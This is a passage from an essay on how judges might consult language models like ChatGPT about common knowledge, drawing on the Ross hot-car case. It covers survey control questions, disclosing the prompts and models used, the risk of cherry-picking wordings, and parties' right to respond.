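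A control question is one of the most useful features. Suppose 92% of respondents agree that the dog in Ross's hot car was in danger. When a second group reads the same story with the temperature changed to 60°F, 20% still agree, perhaps because they tend to say yes or dislike seeing dogs left in cars. If 20% of the first group would also have agreed regardless of the heat, then of the remaining 80 in every hundred, 72 (90%) recognised the danger from heat. Readers can't make this correction to a chatbot's claim that "most people know this."

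The survey would have to describe the shade and the open windows, because the judges disagreed about those details. It also would not settle the case by itself. Even in trademark law, judges treat surveys as one kind of evidence among several and discount those with poor methods. Grimmelman and colleagues mention research suggesting that a survey, or evidence that real customers were confused, only slightly improves a party's odds of winning.

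Newsom's objection that polling is impractical holds for most small cases. A prosecutor in a misdemeanour trial would do better to spend the cost of a poll on an expert, or on measuring the temperature in a similar car. Surveys make more sense for facts that come up repeatedly. One good study of what adults know about heat and parked cars could serve many courts for several years, and researchers could also use it to test models.

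### Rules for consulting a model

When there is no survey, a judge who consults a model should at least ask for a percentage and specify the population and date. Because the reply will look like a poll result, she should also report its likely error. For example, if an estimate of 90% is about as accurate as a survey of 20 people, its typical error is about seven percentage points.

She should also disclose how she queried the model. The judges in *Ross* quoted their questions but did not give the version of ChatGPT or the dates on which they asked. Grimmelman and colleagues suggest that if courts treated models as they treat trademark surveys, a fuller record would include the systems used, the prompts, the variations tried, the outputs and the statistical methods. She should report the failed attempts as well as the successful one, because if a model answers "yes" to three in ten reasonable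 wordings of a question, somebody who tries five of them has an 83% chance of getting at least one "yes" to quote. The court also needs to keep the outputs, since developers withdraw old models.

If a judge discloses the use of a model only in the published judgment, the parties learn of it too late to do much about it. Nothing in the *Ross* opinions suggests that either side had a chance to comment on ChatGPT's answers. Rule 201 gives parties a right to be heard when a court takes judicial notice, and a judge could likewise hear them on any exchange with a model that might affect the result. Grimmelman and colleagues are less concerned about litigants who offer a model's output as evidence, because opponents can then challenge it at trial. When a judge consults a model alone, the parties cannot challenge its answers as they could by cross-examining an expert.

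Argument between the parties is a limited test of a model's answer. Each side could find a model and a wording that favoured it, and without survey data the judge would have little basis for choosing between the answers. Poorer defendants might also be unable to afford someone who can show that a result is fragile. The right to respond is therefore more useful when it lets a party get the answer excluded than when it only lets them offer a rival one.

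Using a model only to challenge one's own assumptions avoids much of the risk of deferring to it. Grimmelman and colleagues support asking for counterarguments, and compare it to tossing a coin and noticing whether one is disappointed by the result. The exercise can help even though the result is random. The table from Palod and colleagues gives this approach some experimental support, since people accepted the fewest wrong answers when they saw arguments on both sides.

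The method goes wrong if the judge treats the more persuasive argument as the model's verdict, because a model can write a better case for one side for reasons unrelated to the truth. It can also produce doubts about anything, and a judge who is already sure may skim past them, as some confident participants did with the explanations in the study by Łajewska and Balog. The judge has to go back to the evidence for each doubt. If the trial judge in *Ross* had asked ChatGPT what might have kept the car cooler, it would probably have listed shade and open windows, and he could have asked the prosecutor what evidence there was about each.
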